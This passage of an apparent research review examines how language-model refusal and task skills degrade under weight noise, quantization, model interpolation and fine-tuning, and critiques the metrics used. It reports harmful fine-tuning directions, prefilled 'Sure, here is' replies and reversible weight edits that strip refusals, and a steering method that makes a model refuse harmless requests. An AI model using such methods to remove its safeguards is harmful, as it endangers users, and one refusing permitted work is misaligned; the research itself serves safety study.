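In 2026, Badkur and Dak tested the scoring method directly. They added Gaussian noise to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, setting it separately for each block of weights, and measured four families of abilities. They also damaged single components to see which abilities depended on them. When they scored the same test both ways, they found that much of the apparent link between particular components and types of ability came from the scoring.

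In the clearest case, Badkur and Dak added ten times as much noise to the attention component of layer 29 as in the whole-model test described below. The damaged model kept 47.4% of its MMLU score when they scored it by likelihood, but only 4.4% when it had to write its answers. The scoring program could not extract an answer from 93.1% of the written replies. They conclude that a likelihood score is not proof that a model with altered weights still works when it has to write.

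The 47.4% also overstates how much the model still knew. If the unaltered model answered about 68% of the questions correctly, a typical score for a model of this kind, the damaged one answered about 32%. Guessing would give 25%, or 37% of the original score. The damaged model therefore kept only about a sixth of the original's above-chance accuracy. Damaging the component ruined both abilities, but likelihood scoring made one of them look half intact.

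With noise of σ = 0.2 throughout the model, scores on tasks with generated answers also fell by very different amounts. The model kept 82.2% of its score on IFEval, which checks whether replies follow precise instructions, such as a word limit, and 45.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Badkur and Dak report a p-value of 0.033 for the difference, which is moderate evidence that it is real. If a model kept 65% of its refusals under the same noise, refusal would be more fragile than following instructions and more robust than mathematics. Averaging the two tasks would give 64% for capability, almost the same as for refusal, and obscure both differences.

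Refusal also varied much more from one random draw of noise to another. Badkur and Dak found a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 67.6% for refusal and under 13% for the other abilities. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' report that different random directions give almost identical curves. Both can be true if draws give similar results inside the flat region and different results near its edge, where some copies have already stopped refusing. Noise that removes more than half of a model's mathematics score is probably well outside the flat region.

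A low mean inflates the coefficient of variation, as it does the other ratios. If the mean refusal rate is 50%, a coefficient of 67.6% implies a standard deviation of 34 points. If the mean is 20%, it implies 14 points. With a standard deviation of 34 points, averaging three noisy copies would leave a standard error of about 20 points, and reducing it to 5 would take nearly 50 copies. Many of the differences between refusal and capability in this debate are smaller than 20 points.

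### Broken replies that count as harmful

When attack success rate (ASR) is measured by checking replies for refusal phrases, nonsense counts as a successful attack because it contains none of those phrases. If a model has an ASR of 13.3%, and damage turns 10% of its replies into nonsense but changes nothing else, the measured ASR rises to 22% even though the model produces no additional harmful replies.

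The gap between the ASR by refusal phrases and the ASR from the HarmBench classifier shows roughly how often a reply contains no refusal phrase but isn't harmful. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, noise at σ = 2 widened the gap from 2.7 points to 11.7, but rounding the weights to 4 bits narrowed it to 1.8. The classifier must therefore have labeled as harmful nearly all of the replies that replaced refusals after rounding, which makes the 4-bit result more worrying than the noise result at a similar ASR.

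Using a language model as the judge does not necessarily solve the problem, because different judges can disagree about whether safety has degraded. Liu and colleagues also gave Llama some extra safety training and then added noise. Raising σ from 2 to 3 increased perplexity from 21.7 to 63.6, a sign that the text was getting worse. The ASR rose from 10.7% to 38.0% when measured with Llama Guard, but barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.3%, when measured with the HarmBench classifier.

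The HarmBench classifier can err in the opposite direction. A model that has lost both its refusals and its competence will fail to carry out harmful requests, so it will look safe. That result is correct for a company that only wants to know whether its model can cause harm, but it misleads a researcher who wants to know whether the model still refuses.

Phrase lists can also make broken behaviour look safe. When Peng and colleagues gave LLaMA2's base model the chat model's prompt format, its ASR was below 100%, even though nobody had trained it to refuse. The base model had repeated the system prompt, which tells the model to avoid "unethical" and "illegal" content, and the phrase list counted the repetition as a refusal.

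### Curves stretched to the same height

Chen and colleagues plot all abilities on one scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is best. They convert each score S with

(highest S − S) / (highest S − lowest S),

taking the highest and lowest values from that ability's own curve. This makes the curves easy to compare by eye, but it changes what an equal distance on the plot means. If general knowledge ranges from 76% down to 25%, a loss of 5 points covers a tenth of the plot's height. If safety ranges from 100% to 0%, the same loss covers a twentieth. General knowledge would look twice as sensitive.

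The lowest value also depends on where the researchers stop adding noise. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score falls from a high of 0.89 to 0 over the full range, but it is still 0.83 at α = 2.5 × 10⁻³. If the tests had stopped there, the same formula would have shown this 6-point drop as a complete loss.

Chen and colleagues also define a strict basin as the region in which the rescaled value is exactly 0. The unaltered Qwen scores 0.88 on coding, slightly less than its best noisy copies, so by this definition it lies just outside its own coding basin. The plots still show where each ability collapses, because a fall from 0.74 to 0.11 is obvious on any scale. They are much less reliable for comparing the small losses that show what fails first, so the raw scores are better for that comparison.

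### Verdicts that change when the weights do not

A model with unchanged weights can refuse a request on one run and comply with it on the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens in four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature sets how randomly the model picks words). Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from another developer, labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

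Between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. Part of this came from the middle category, partial answers. The average fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen merged partial answers with refusals, and to 17.8% when Larsen merged them with compliance.

Even at temperature 0, where the software should always pick the most probable word, 5% to 12% of requests changed label between seeds. Small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change the text. Llama-3.1-8B gave five identical replies to 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen2.5-7B to only 17.6%. The judge also gave mixed labels to 5.8% of the Qwen requests that had five identical replies.

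Changed verdicts are therefore poor evidence that an altered model is less safe, as Kaya's 8-bit copies also showed. Instability affects the overall ASR much less. If the verdicts on 30 out of 300 requests are equally likely to go either way, rerunning the same model will change about 15 of them, but the standard deviation of the ASR is only about one point. Ordinary instability could easily explain a difference of one or two points, but it can't explain the 10-point rise in Llama-3-8B's ASR with 4-bit weights.

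The choice of judge had a larger effect. Larsen had a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, label about 35,000 of the same replies, from two of the four models. It labeled 5.6% of them as full compliance, while Claude labeled 8.3%. When partial answers also counted as harmful, the figures were 13.0% and 19.6%. The ASR for the same replies can range from 5.6% to 19.6%, depending on the judge and whether partial answers count. That 14-point range is as wide as the whole increase that Llama Guard measured in Llama-3-8B at σ = 2, so ASRs from papers that used different judges can hardly be compared.

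Unstable verdicts were most common for requests whose harmfulness is debatable. Larsen classed 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text as unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm. Refusal will probably look more sensitive to noise in a study with many borderline requests than in one with only plainly dangerous requests. Larsen did not run the same test on mathematics or coding, so these results don't show that refusals are less stable than task answers.

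### A minimum design for a fair comparison

A fair test would measure refusal and task skill on the same copies of the model, each perturbed in a random direction. The perturbations should range from too small to change either ability to large enough that both collapse, with closely spaced sizes around the first losses. To test rounding as well as noise, researchers would scale the real rounding error up and down in the same way.

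The model should write out its answers in both the safety and capability tests, with the same temperature and length limit. Scoring the capability tasks by answer likelihood as well would show whether a model has lost its knowledge or only its ability to express it. Researchers should report scores for an easy task and a hard task separately instead of averaging them.

A better comparison would use questions and harmful requests on which the unaltered model scores about the same, say 75% on each. The share of the original score kept and the rise in failures would then always give the same ranking, and both scores could rise as well as fall. The comparison also needs a measured floor for each ability, which is the score from random guessing for the questions and the score of a copy of the model with refusals removed for safety. Testing harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones would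 show whether a higher safety score only means that the model refuses more of everything.

One judge should label all the harmful-request replies without being told which copy of the model wrote them, using a separate category for broken text. People should check a sample from every noise level, because a judge that works well on fluent replies may fail on damaged ones. The unaltered model should also be run several times to measure how much its scores vary without any change to the weights. Larsen found that one reply per request was enough for Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0, where it matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, the match rate fell to 90.3%.

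The more the results vary, the more random directions researchers should test. Twenty is a reasonable start, with more near the point where refusal begins to fail. The researchers should publish the raw scores and give the width of each ability at several tolerances chosen in advance. If refusal has the smaller width at 2, 5, 10 and 20 points, it fails sooner in that model. If the order changes with the tolerance, they should report that there is no single answer for that model.

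Testing ten perturbation sizes in each of 20 directions, with 500 harmful requests and 500 task questions, would require 200,000 replies per model. This is feasible, since Prasad and Pal scored more replies than that in their study of quantization. Chen and colleagues come closest to this design because they generated answers for every ability. However, each of their plots shows one random direction, and their safety score starts at 100%, so it could only fall.

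## What happens along lines between two trained models

The studies also move the weights in different directions, and the direction can matter even more than the choice of metric. Random noise has no target, while fine-tuning pushes the weights towards particular behaviour and merging moves one model straight towards another. Researchers study such targeted changes by interpolating between two models, and sometimes extend the line past either one.

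Refusals have to disappear somewhere on the line from a chat model to its base model. Knowledge differs much less between the two, as Wee and colleagues' scores for Llama-3.1-8B showed, so it would not be surprising if safety fell further than capability along the way. The open question is how far the weights can move before refusals start to decline, and whether any task skill declines first.

### Between LLaMA2 and its chat version

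Peng and colleagues interpolated between the weights of LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-7B-chat in twenty steps and tested each resulting model on 80 AdvBench requests. The two models use different prompt formats, so the researchers ran the test twice, once with plain text and once with the chat format, which includes LLaMA2's system prompt. The chat model fulfilled far fewer requests than the base model in both formats.

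With the chat format, mixtures close to the chat model were as safe as the chat model. This surprised Peng and colleagues because they knew how easily fine-tuning can remove refusals. Someone could therefore undo part of LLaMA2's later training without any measured loss of safety.

Results near the base model are harder to interpret, because some of the base model's apparent refusals in the chat format were only repetitions of the system prompt. Mixtures near the base model may also have repeated the prompt, in which case the curve understates how much safety they lost. Peng and colleagues measured only the attack success rate along this line, so their results can't show whether mathematical ability or general knowledge changed before refusals did.

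Peng and colleagues also compared two fine-tuned copies of LLaMA2-7B-chat. After five passes through 100 harmful examples, one copy fulfilled 95.4% of AdvBench's 520 requests. The other, trained for ten passes on 100 harmful and 100 safe examples, stayed safe. They say the safe examples kept the model inside its safety basin. But the second copy processed four times as many examples, so its weights may well have moved as far as the first copy's, but in a safer direction.

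### Three lines from Qwen2.5-7B

Chen and colleagues scored safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge along three lines, all starting from the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. The first line leads to Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official model from the same developer. The second leads to a copy they fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers. The third leads to a copy they fine-tuned for only ten steps on AdvBench, to make it comply with harmful requests.

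The three models lie at very different distances from the starting point, so Chen and colleagues gave every line the same scale. They divided each difference in weights by its own length and multiplied it by the typical length of a random step:

δ = √D · (θ₁ − θ₀) / ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖,

where D is the number of weights. Moving to θ₀ + αδ then covers the same distance as random noise of strength α.

Moving the weights towards the official model affected all the scores much as random noise does. Moving them towards the Alpaca model made the flat region narrower and its edges steeper. Moving them towards the harmfully tuned model made safety collapse quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up about as well as under random noise. This is the clearest gap between safety and capability in any of these interpolation tests.

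### How far away the trained models are

Chen and colleagues also list the distances between models. They put the radius of Qwen2.5-7B's basin under random noise at about 251, in the same units.

| Model | Distance from Qwen2.5-7B's chat version | Share of the basin's radius |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 | 725% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model | 26 | 10% |
| Alpaca copy, higher learning rate | 3.1 | 1.3% |
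| Alpaca copy, lower learning rate | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| AdvBench copy | 0.071 | 0.03% |

The rescaled lines therefore run far past the two copies that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned. In the random-noise tests, the smallest step was α = 0.0005, a distance of about 42. If they used the same spacing here, the first point on the harmful line was nearly 600 times as far from the starting model as the harmfully tuned model was. The narrowing on the Alpaca line also reflects an exaggerated version of Alpaca training, so it doesn't show that one ordinary round damages Qwen.

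Qwen's weights are a distance of 26 from those of its base model. Random noise with a length of 84, more than three times that distance, left Qwen's safety score unchanged. Chen and colleagues did not score the base model, because they found that base models can't hold a conversation. But if Qwen's base model refuses as unreliably as most do, the step of 26 to the base model weakens safety more than much larger random steps do.

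Chen and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning preserves earlier abilities as long as the model stays inside the basin. The table shows that distance alone can't guarantee this for refusal, since the base model and the AdvBench copy are both well inside. A long distance doesn't always ruin a model, either. DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model is highly capable, even though it lies 359 away from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model DeepSeek built it from. Someone planning to merge two models therefore can't tell from the distance between them whether the result will still refuse.

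### Why a tiny step can do more than a large one

These results are compatible with refusal being robust to random noise. In a space with D dimensions, a random step of length L typically moves only about L/√D along any one chosen direction. For Qwen2.5-7B, √D is about 84,000, so random noise with a length of 251 moves the model only about 0.003 along the harmful direction. The AdvBench copy lies 0.071 along it, about 24 times as far. Noise would need a length of nearly 6,000 to move the model that far by chance, and noise much smaller than that would already wreck the model.

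Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much damage a step in any direction can do. Let p(θ) be the average score of many copies of a model after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. Then

p(θ₁) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(θ₀)) − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.003 and a starting score of 90%, the guaranteed score is 48% at a distance of 0.004 and only 2% at 0.01. The AdvBench copy is seven times further away than that, so the theorem promises essentially nothing about its safety.

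The same formula applies to any score between 0 and 1, including scores for mathematics and coding, so it gives no reason to expect refusal to have more dangerous directions than other abilities do.

### What the harmful line can and can't show

The collapse on the harmful line proves that the weights can move in a safety-specific direction, one that removes refusal and leaves other skills in place. This matters for security because an attacker can find such a direction with very little training.

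But this result doesn't show that safety is narrower in general, because Chen and colleagues chose the line by training a model to stop refusing. They also trained and tested on the same collection of requests, and the model learned to begin its replies with "Sure, here is". A developer could instead train a copy to get sums wrong while refusing as before. Along the line to that copy, mathematical ability would collapse and safety would hold, but that wouldn't show that mathematical ability is fragile in general.

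Capability is also more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others. Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters and measured how well it predicted web text after changes to its weights. Random noise of α = 0.01 raised its perplexity from about 21 to 23. Fine-tuning on program code raised it to about 154, despite moving the weights only a hundredth as far. The model is tiny by current standards, and the test measures text prediction, not task skill. Even so, a large difference between random and trained directions is not unique to refusal.

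To compare the abilities equally, researchers would train separate copies of the model to lose refusal, mathematics or coding, using the same number of examples for each. The ability that disappeared after the shortest step, with the least damage to the others, would arguably be the most fragile under deliberate attack. This differs from fragility under rounding or noise, which do not target refusal.

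Chen and colleagues' test with insecure code is stronger evidence for a weakness specific to safety, because its training data contained no examples of accepting harmful requests. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned to insert hidden security flaws into code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues calculated the direction in which that training data pushes Qwen2.5-7B, and did the same for data that paired the same coding prompts with secure answers. The safe region on AdvBench was much narrower along the insecure direction, while MMLU scores stayed flat over similarly wide regions along both.

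So training on something other than harmful requests can also move a model along a line where safety holds over a narrower range than general knowledge. This should worry companies that fine-tune on data they haven't checked. However, the data taught the model to deceive its users, which is related to safety. Chen and colleagues also didn't score coding, which the insecure examples might be most likely to damage.

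### The "narrow safety basin"

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, compared two kinds of line through an aligned checkpoint. The alignment line passes through the base model and the aligned model. The harmful line points towards a copy fine-tuned on harmful examples. For each, they measured the longest step at which the model stayed acceptably safe:

| Model | Alignment line | Harmful line | Ratio |
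|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call this shape a narrow safety basin. The small numbers for the harmful line agree with Chen and colleagues' result and have the same limitation, because harmful training determined the direction.

The large widths along the alignment line are ambiguous because the definition keeps the longest safe step in either direction, towards the base model or away from it. The base model lies on the line, so safety must be lost somewhere in that direction. The large widths may mostly describe steps away from the base model, which amplify the effect of alignment training.

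Yang and colleagues treat movement at right angles to the alignment line as the main danger. They found that harmful fine-tuning moves the model almost exactly at right angles to the line, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. But random directions were also nearly at right angles to it (0.0085), and the model stayed safe over a wide range of random steps, so movement at right angles to the line is not in itself a sign of danger.

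If harmful fine-tuning reversed alignment training, the cosine between its weight change and the alignment direction would be close to −1. A value near zero means that it removes refusals in another way. A chat model can therefore lose its refusals by moving back towards its base model or by moving roughly perpendicular to that path, and we learn little about one route by testing the other.

Yang and colleagues turned their idea into a training method that penalises movement at right angles to the alignment line. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat to sort news articles by topic, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe replies to 17.6% of malicious requests, compared with 4.0% when the penalty was added. Accuracy on the news task was 84.3% in both cases. When they penalised movement along the alignment line instead, the share of unsafe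 replies stayed high.

The method clearly helps, but the reason is less certain. If the alignment direction is a single line, a penalty on movement at right angles to it discourages nearly all movement, while a penalty on movement along it discourages almost none. Some of the benefit could therefore come from keeping the weights closer to where they started. Comparing the method with an equally strong penalty on movement in every direction would separate this effect from any benefit specific to the alignment direction.

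Yang and colleagues measured task accuracy only on the finished fine-tuned models, and measured only safety along the lines. Their widths therefore show that safety depends strongly on direction, but they don't show whether mathematics or coding would have had a larger or smaller width along the same lines.

### Turning refusal up step by step

Moving along a trained direction can also make a model refuse more. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tested a method called weight steering on Gemma-3-4B. The method trains two copies of the model on the same requests, one to refuse and one to comply. Subtracting the complying copy's weights from the refusing copy's gives a direction, and adding α times that direction to the original model's weights makes it more likely to refuse.

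One version aimed to make Gemma refuse requests for health advice. The table shows how often it refused those requests and how often it refused harmless ones:

| Strength α | Health requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 47.2% | 4.2% |
| 1.5 | 89.0% | 40.2% |
| 2.0 | 99.0% | 89.2% |
| 2.5 | 99.8% | 96.8% |

Kasliwal and colleagues call the jump in refusals of harmless requests between adjacent strengths a cliff. They found similar jumps for legal advice, from 3.2% to 34.4%, and for sexual content, from 3.6% to 32.2%. For hate speech, the rate was still 4.2% at a strength of 2.0 and then rose to 23.8%. The strength at which the cliff occurs therefore depends on what the two copies learned to refuse.

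This supports the view that refusal can change abruptly as the weights move steadily in one direction. But the steps of 0.5 are coarse, and the rise for health advice continues by another 49 points over the next step. The odds of refusing a harmless request grew by a factor of about 15 between strengths 1.0 and 1.5, and by about 12 between 1.5 and 2.0. A steep but smooth S-shaped curve would fit these numbers as well as a sudden jump would. Kasliwal and colleagues also say that refusal changes smoothly when they edit only the output weights of the model's feed-forward blocks, so the abruptness may depend on which weights move.

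They did not report task accuracy across these strengths, but they did for a more selective method that edits less than 5% of the weights. At the strength they chose for crime-related requests, Gemma refused 90.8% of them, up from 34.8%. Its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.7% on MMLU and fell from 78.2% to 76.7% on school mathematics. Refusal and capability were less separable in Llama-3.1-8B, where an edit that raised refusals of sexual requests from 8.4% to 63.8% also lowered the model's score for following precise instructions from 73.9% to 65.4%.

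Refusal can thus change a lot in either direction while most task scores barely change. Kasliwal and colleagues warn that subtracting their edit instead of adding it would suppress refusal. An attacker with the edit could make a targeted change to the weights that random noise would almost never produce.

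## Explanation by decision margins and number of decisions

An attacker can aim a weight change at refusal, but rounding and random noise don't target any particular behaviour. If they damage one behaviour before another, the model must produce the two in different ways. One possible difference is the margin by which the model prefers each word it chooses over the runner-up. A choice with a large margin should survive a disturbance that would change a choice with a small one. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) credits Dutta and colleagues (2024) with using margins to explain why compressed models change their answers.

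### From noise in the weights to a different word

A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. In the simplest setting, it writes the token with the highest logit. The decision margin m is the highest logit minus the second-highest. For a harmful request, the token with the highest logit might begin a refusal, and the token with the second-highest might be "Sure".

Suppose that every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let ∇m be the list of rates at which m changes as each weight changes. For small noise,

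m(θ + σz) ≈ m(θ) + σ(∇m · z),

where z is a list of independent standard normal numbers. A weighted sum of independent normal numbers is also normal, so the margin changes by a normal amount with standard deviation σ‖∇m‖. The rival wins if the margin falls below zero, which happens with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−m / (σ‖∇m‖)).

The table gives this probability for two margins as the noise grows:

| Standard deviation of the change in margin | Margin of 4 | Margin of 1 |
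|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | practically 0% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.003% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 31% |
| 4 | 16% | 40% |

With a margin of 4, almost no decisions flip until the noise is fairly strong, while with a margin of 1, flips begin early and increase gradually. If most decisions in a test have wide margins, the score will therefore stay flat at first and then fall, forming a basin. A well-aligned model may have wide margins on plainly harmful requests, whereas an exam usually includes many questions with narrow margins.

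The formula applies only to small noise and a single competing option. It never gives a probability above 50%, so it can't describe the total collapse far from the checkpoint, where a model refuses nothing or writes gibberish.

Two decisions with the same margin can also differ in ‖∇m‖, their sensitivity to the weights. Chang and colleagues found one reason why some inputs are more sensitive than others. Pieces of text that produced smaller internal signals in a model's later layers had larger rounding errors, with a correlation of about −0.8 in the last layer of Llama-3-70B. The model rescales these signals before using them, which tends to leave the small ones larger than the rest, so they amplify the errors in the weights. Chang and colleagues measured text prediction, not refusal, but a refusal with a wide margin could presumably be less secure than one with a narrower margin if it is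 more sensitive to the weights.

### How well margins predict changed decisions

A decision's margin is a good predictor of whether it will change. *The Vulnerability Window* tested the formula on reward models, which score replies instead of writing them, in 30 combinations of model and 4-bit method. Between 89% and 100% of the changed decisions had margins within two standard deviations of the noise. The formula overestimated the number of changes in every combination, typically by 20% to 45%.

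*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports a closer match between predicted and observed flip rates for two models that fill in many positions of a text at once. Both solved school mathematics problems with weights and internal signals stored in 4 bits. After the researchers fitted the size of the noise to the data, the predictions were off by an average of 0.1 percentage points in one model and 0.8 in the other. About half of the near ties flipped, as expected if the noise had no preferred direction.

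Less direct measures of certainty show a similar pattern. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one model gave its top answer a probability below 70% on 16.3% of the test questions, and these questions accounted for 86% to 90% of the changes at 4 bits. Even among the 18,125 answers with a probability of at least 90%, 11 changed in one 4-bit copy.

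Margins may also explain why larger models tolerate more noise. In *The Vulnerability Window*, the noise from 4-bit rounding was 34% as large as the spread of the margins in the Qwen3 reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, but 10% as large in the one with 8 billion. The share of decisions within two standard deviations of a tie fell from 24.9% to 7.0%. Chat models may behave the same way, though nobody in these studies measured how refusal margins grow with size.

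A flip can make a right decision wrong or a wrong one right, so the effect on an overall score depends on how many decisions of each kind the model started with. At 4 bits, the smallest of those reward models changed 133 of its about 2,613 right decisions to wrong (about 5%) and 71 of its about 372 wrong decisions to right (about 19%). Accuracy fell even though wrong decisions flipped at a higher rate, because there were so many more right ones.

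The same arithmetic applies to refusal. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and rounding its weights flips 5% of its refusals and 19% of its compliant replies. The refusal rate falls by about 4 points, even though each refusal is much less likely to flip than each compliant reply. On jailbreak prompts that the model complies with half the time, the same flip rates would increase refusals.

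### Five decisions or a hundred

A behaviour can also depend on many decisions in a row. If each decisive token has a 1% chance of flipping, independently of the others, the chance that none of n tokens flips is 0.99ⁿ, which is 95% for 5 tokens and 37% for 100.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. A worked solution or a program can go wrong in many more places. If the decision margins are equal, long reasoning and coding should therefore fail before refusal does. Consistent with this, coding failed early in Chen and colleagues' noise tests, and Badkur and Dak found a much larger loss on mathematics than on following instructions.

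The advantage of a short behaviour is smaller than the gap between 95% and 37% suggests. For all 100 tokens to survive 95% of the time, each can flip only about 0.05% of the time, which requires a margin of 3.3 standard deviations. Five tokens need a margin of 2.3 standard deviations for the same survival rate. Refusal would lose its whole advantage if its margins were about 30% smaller than those in a long calculation. Smaller margins might explain why mathematics lasted slightly longer than refusal in Chen and colleagues' Qwen model, although they did not measure margins.

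Some of Kaya's results support the emphasis on opening tokens. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts dropped by 10 points when the model began its own replies. When Kaya started the replies to the same prompts with "Sure, here is", the difference was only 1.3 points and no longer significant, so rounding mostly affected how the reply began in this model.

Qwen2.5-3B behaved differently. When the original model began its own replies, it almost never complied with plainly harmful requests, and rounding had a smaller effect in that setting. When the reply already began with two compliant tokens, the 4-bit copy continued into harmful content 6.8 points more often than the original. Rounding seems to have weakened the model's ability to return to refusing after a compliant start. Refusal can therefore depend on more than the first few tokens of a reply, especially when an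 attacker controls those tokens.

### Where independence fails

The 0.99ⁿ calculation assumes that each token survives independently, but all the tokens come from the same altered weights, so their errors may be correlated. At the opposite extreme, 1% of altered copies would get every decisive token wrong and the other 99% would get them all right. A 100-token behaviour would then survive 99% of the time, compared with 37% if tokens survived independently. Real models probably fall between these figures, but no study covered here measured where.

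Most tokens are not decisive, either. In Kaya's 8-bit copies, the wording of most replies changed, but the rate of harmful replies hardly did. *The Vulnerability Window* reports a similar result for reward models that picked the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem. Quantization changed the chosen solution in 15% to 66% of problems but the final answer in only 3% to 10%, because many solutions reach the same answer. Counting every token as a decision would greatly exaggerate a reply's fragility.

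Damage to the weights can also make a model's reply longer, which gives the model more decisions to get wrong. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, found that models whose weights were rounded to 2 bits often wrote much longer chains of reasoning, repeated themselves and reached the length limit before answering.

Output length seems to matter in practice. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that, on tasks where the model writes its answer, length predicted which answers changed as accurately as the margin did. The study tested small numerical differences caused by shortcuts in the software that serves a model, not rounded weights. Longer outputs also tend to come from harder questions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of decisions.

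### Mathematical reasoning after rounding

Mathematics is a natural test, because a solution has many steps and a wrong step often spoils the answer. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, rounded seven chat models and tested them on GSM8K and on MATH, which contains harder competition problems. These are the results with 4-bit GPTQ, with the relative loss in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K before → after | MATH before → after |
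|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0% → 78.9% (1%) | 50.7% → 46.0% (9%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.3% → 71.6% (7%) | 45.8% → 42.7% (7%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.6% → 39.6% (13%) | 20.6% → 15.8% (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.0% → 85.1% (2%) | 72.5% → 69.6% (4%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.4% → 79.8% (2%) | 63.3% → 55.0% (13%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68.2% → 59.9% (12%) | 43.7% → 31.2% (29%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 43.4% → 26.6% (39%) | 24.0% → 7.2% (70%) |

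The 70% loss comes from the smallest model, which solved only a quarter of the MATH problems before quantization. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen lost 4%. Across AWQ and GPTQ, the relative loss was larger on MATH than on GSM8K in 13 of 14 comparisons, but the loss in percentage points was larger in only 9. The larger relative losses agree with the decision-count argument if solutions to MATH problems contain more decisive steps, but harder problems probably have thinner margins too, which could also explain them.

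Li and colleagues also looked for the first wrong step in each failed solution. Errors tended to start early and carry through to the answer. This doesn't necessarily mean that early steps are more fragile. Even if every step were equally likely to fail, the first error would be most likely at step one, because it can occur at a later step only if all the earlier steps were correct.

The rounded models' recovery after brief training is better evidence for thin decision margins. Rounding mostly added errors of method and calculation, not misunderstandings of the problem. Training the models for three to five minutes on as few as 332 selected examples brought their mathematical performance back towards its original level. So little training seems more likely to have restored choices that rounding had narrowly overturned than to have taught the models mathematics again.

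Li and colleagues did not test refusal, so none of this shows that mathematics breaks before refusal. Comparisons with other studies are rough because two GPTQ copies of the same model can differ, but they mostly go against the prediction. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B lost 68 points of refusal when scored by keyword, or 44 when scored by a judge model. Li and colleagues' GPTQ copy of the same model lost 6 points on GSM8K and 5 on MATH. Different software may explain part of that gap, but refusal is a five-token behaviour and should not have lost so much more than mathematics if its margins were nearly as wide.

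### Shrinking margins and shifted margins

The formula assumes noise that is as likely to raise a margin as to lower it. The shrinkage that Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama reported conflicts with this. In *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (2026), they describe it as roughly linear, which one can write as

m′ ≈ c·m + b,

where m′ is the margin after rounding, c is less than 1 and b is a constant offset. They use the fit to predict which decisions will break.

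Multiplying a positive margin by a positive factor c can't flip the decision by itself, but shrinking the margin makes noise more likely to flip it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and c = 0.7, a margin of 4 flips 8.1% of the time instead of 2.3%, and a margin of 1 flips 36% of the time instead of 31%. Shrinkage therefore raises the flip rate proportionally more for decisions with large margins, and could break refusals that looked secure under random noise alone.

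*Sirius-Tiamat* (November 2026) found a negative offset instead of shrinkage in a model with 421 million parameters. A negative offset also lowers every margin. For weight rounding, the linear fit still predicted the share of flipped decisions on new items to within 1.1 percentage points, but the error reached 9 points when the researchers deleted layers or otherwise cut parts out of the model. Margins may therefore predict flips fairly well under rounding but poorly under other kinds of compression.

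The disagreement could partly come from how margins are measured. If a model has many options and the margin is one option's lead over its closest rival, noise with no preferred direction will lower the average margin, because it usually raises at least one rival's score relative to that option's. *HiFA4* (2026) found lower margins after 4-bit rounding inside a model's attention calculations, even on questions that every version answered correctly. Shrinkage and an offset would both lower margins on such questions, so this result is consistent with either. *The Vulnerability Window* found shrinkage in some formats, but allowing for it did not improve predictions on new data.

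### Weak refusals and one-sided shifts

In *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization* (2026), Razan and Shivam compared rounding with random noise and applied the margin account to refusal by measuring the margin of a reply's first token. The noise model predicted too few flips, but Kaya reports that the refusals that broke were those with the weakest support before rounding. Looking only at the first token keeps the number of decisions from affecting the comparison, so this is a fairly clean test of margins.

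*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports something similar for models that use software tools. Rounding mostly made a model's existing occasional errors more frequent, and only 0.18% of the failures were of a new kind. If refusal works the same way, a rounded model should first begin to fulfil the harmful requests that the original sometimes fulfilled under random sampling. A developer could look for these requests before rounding the weights.

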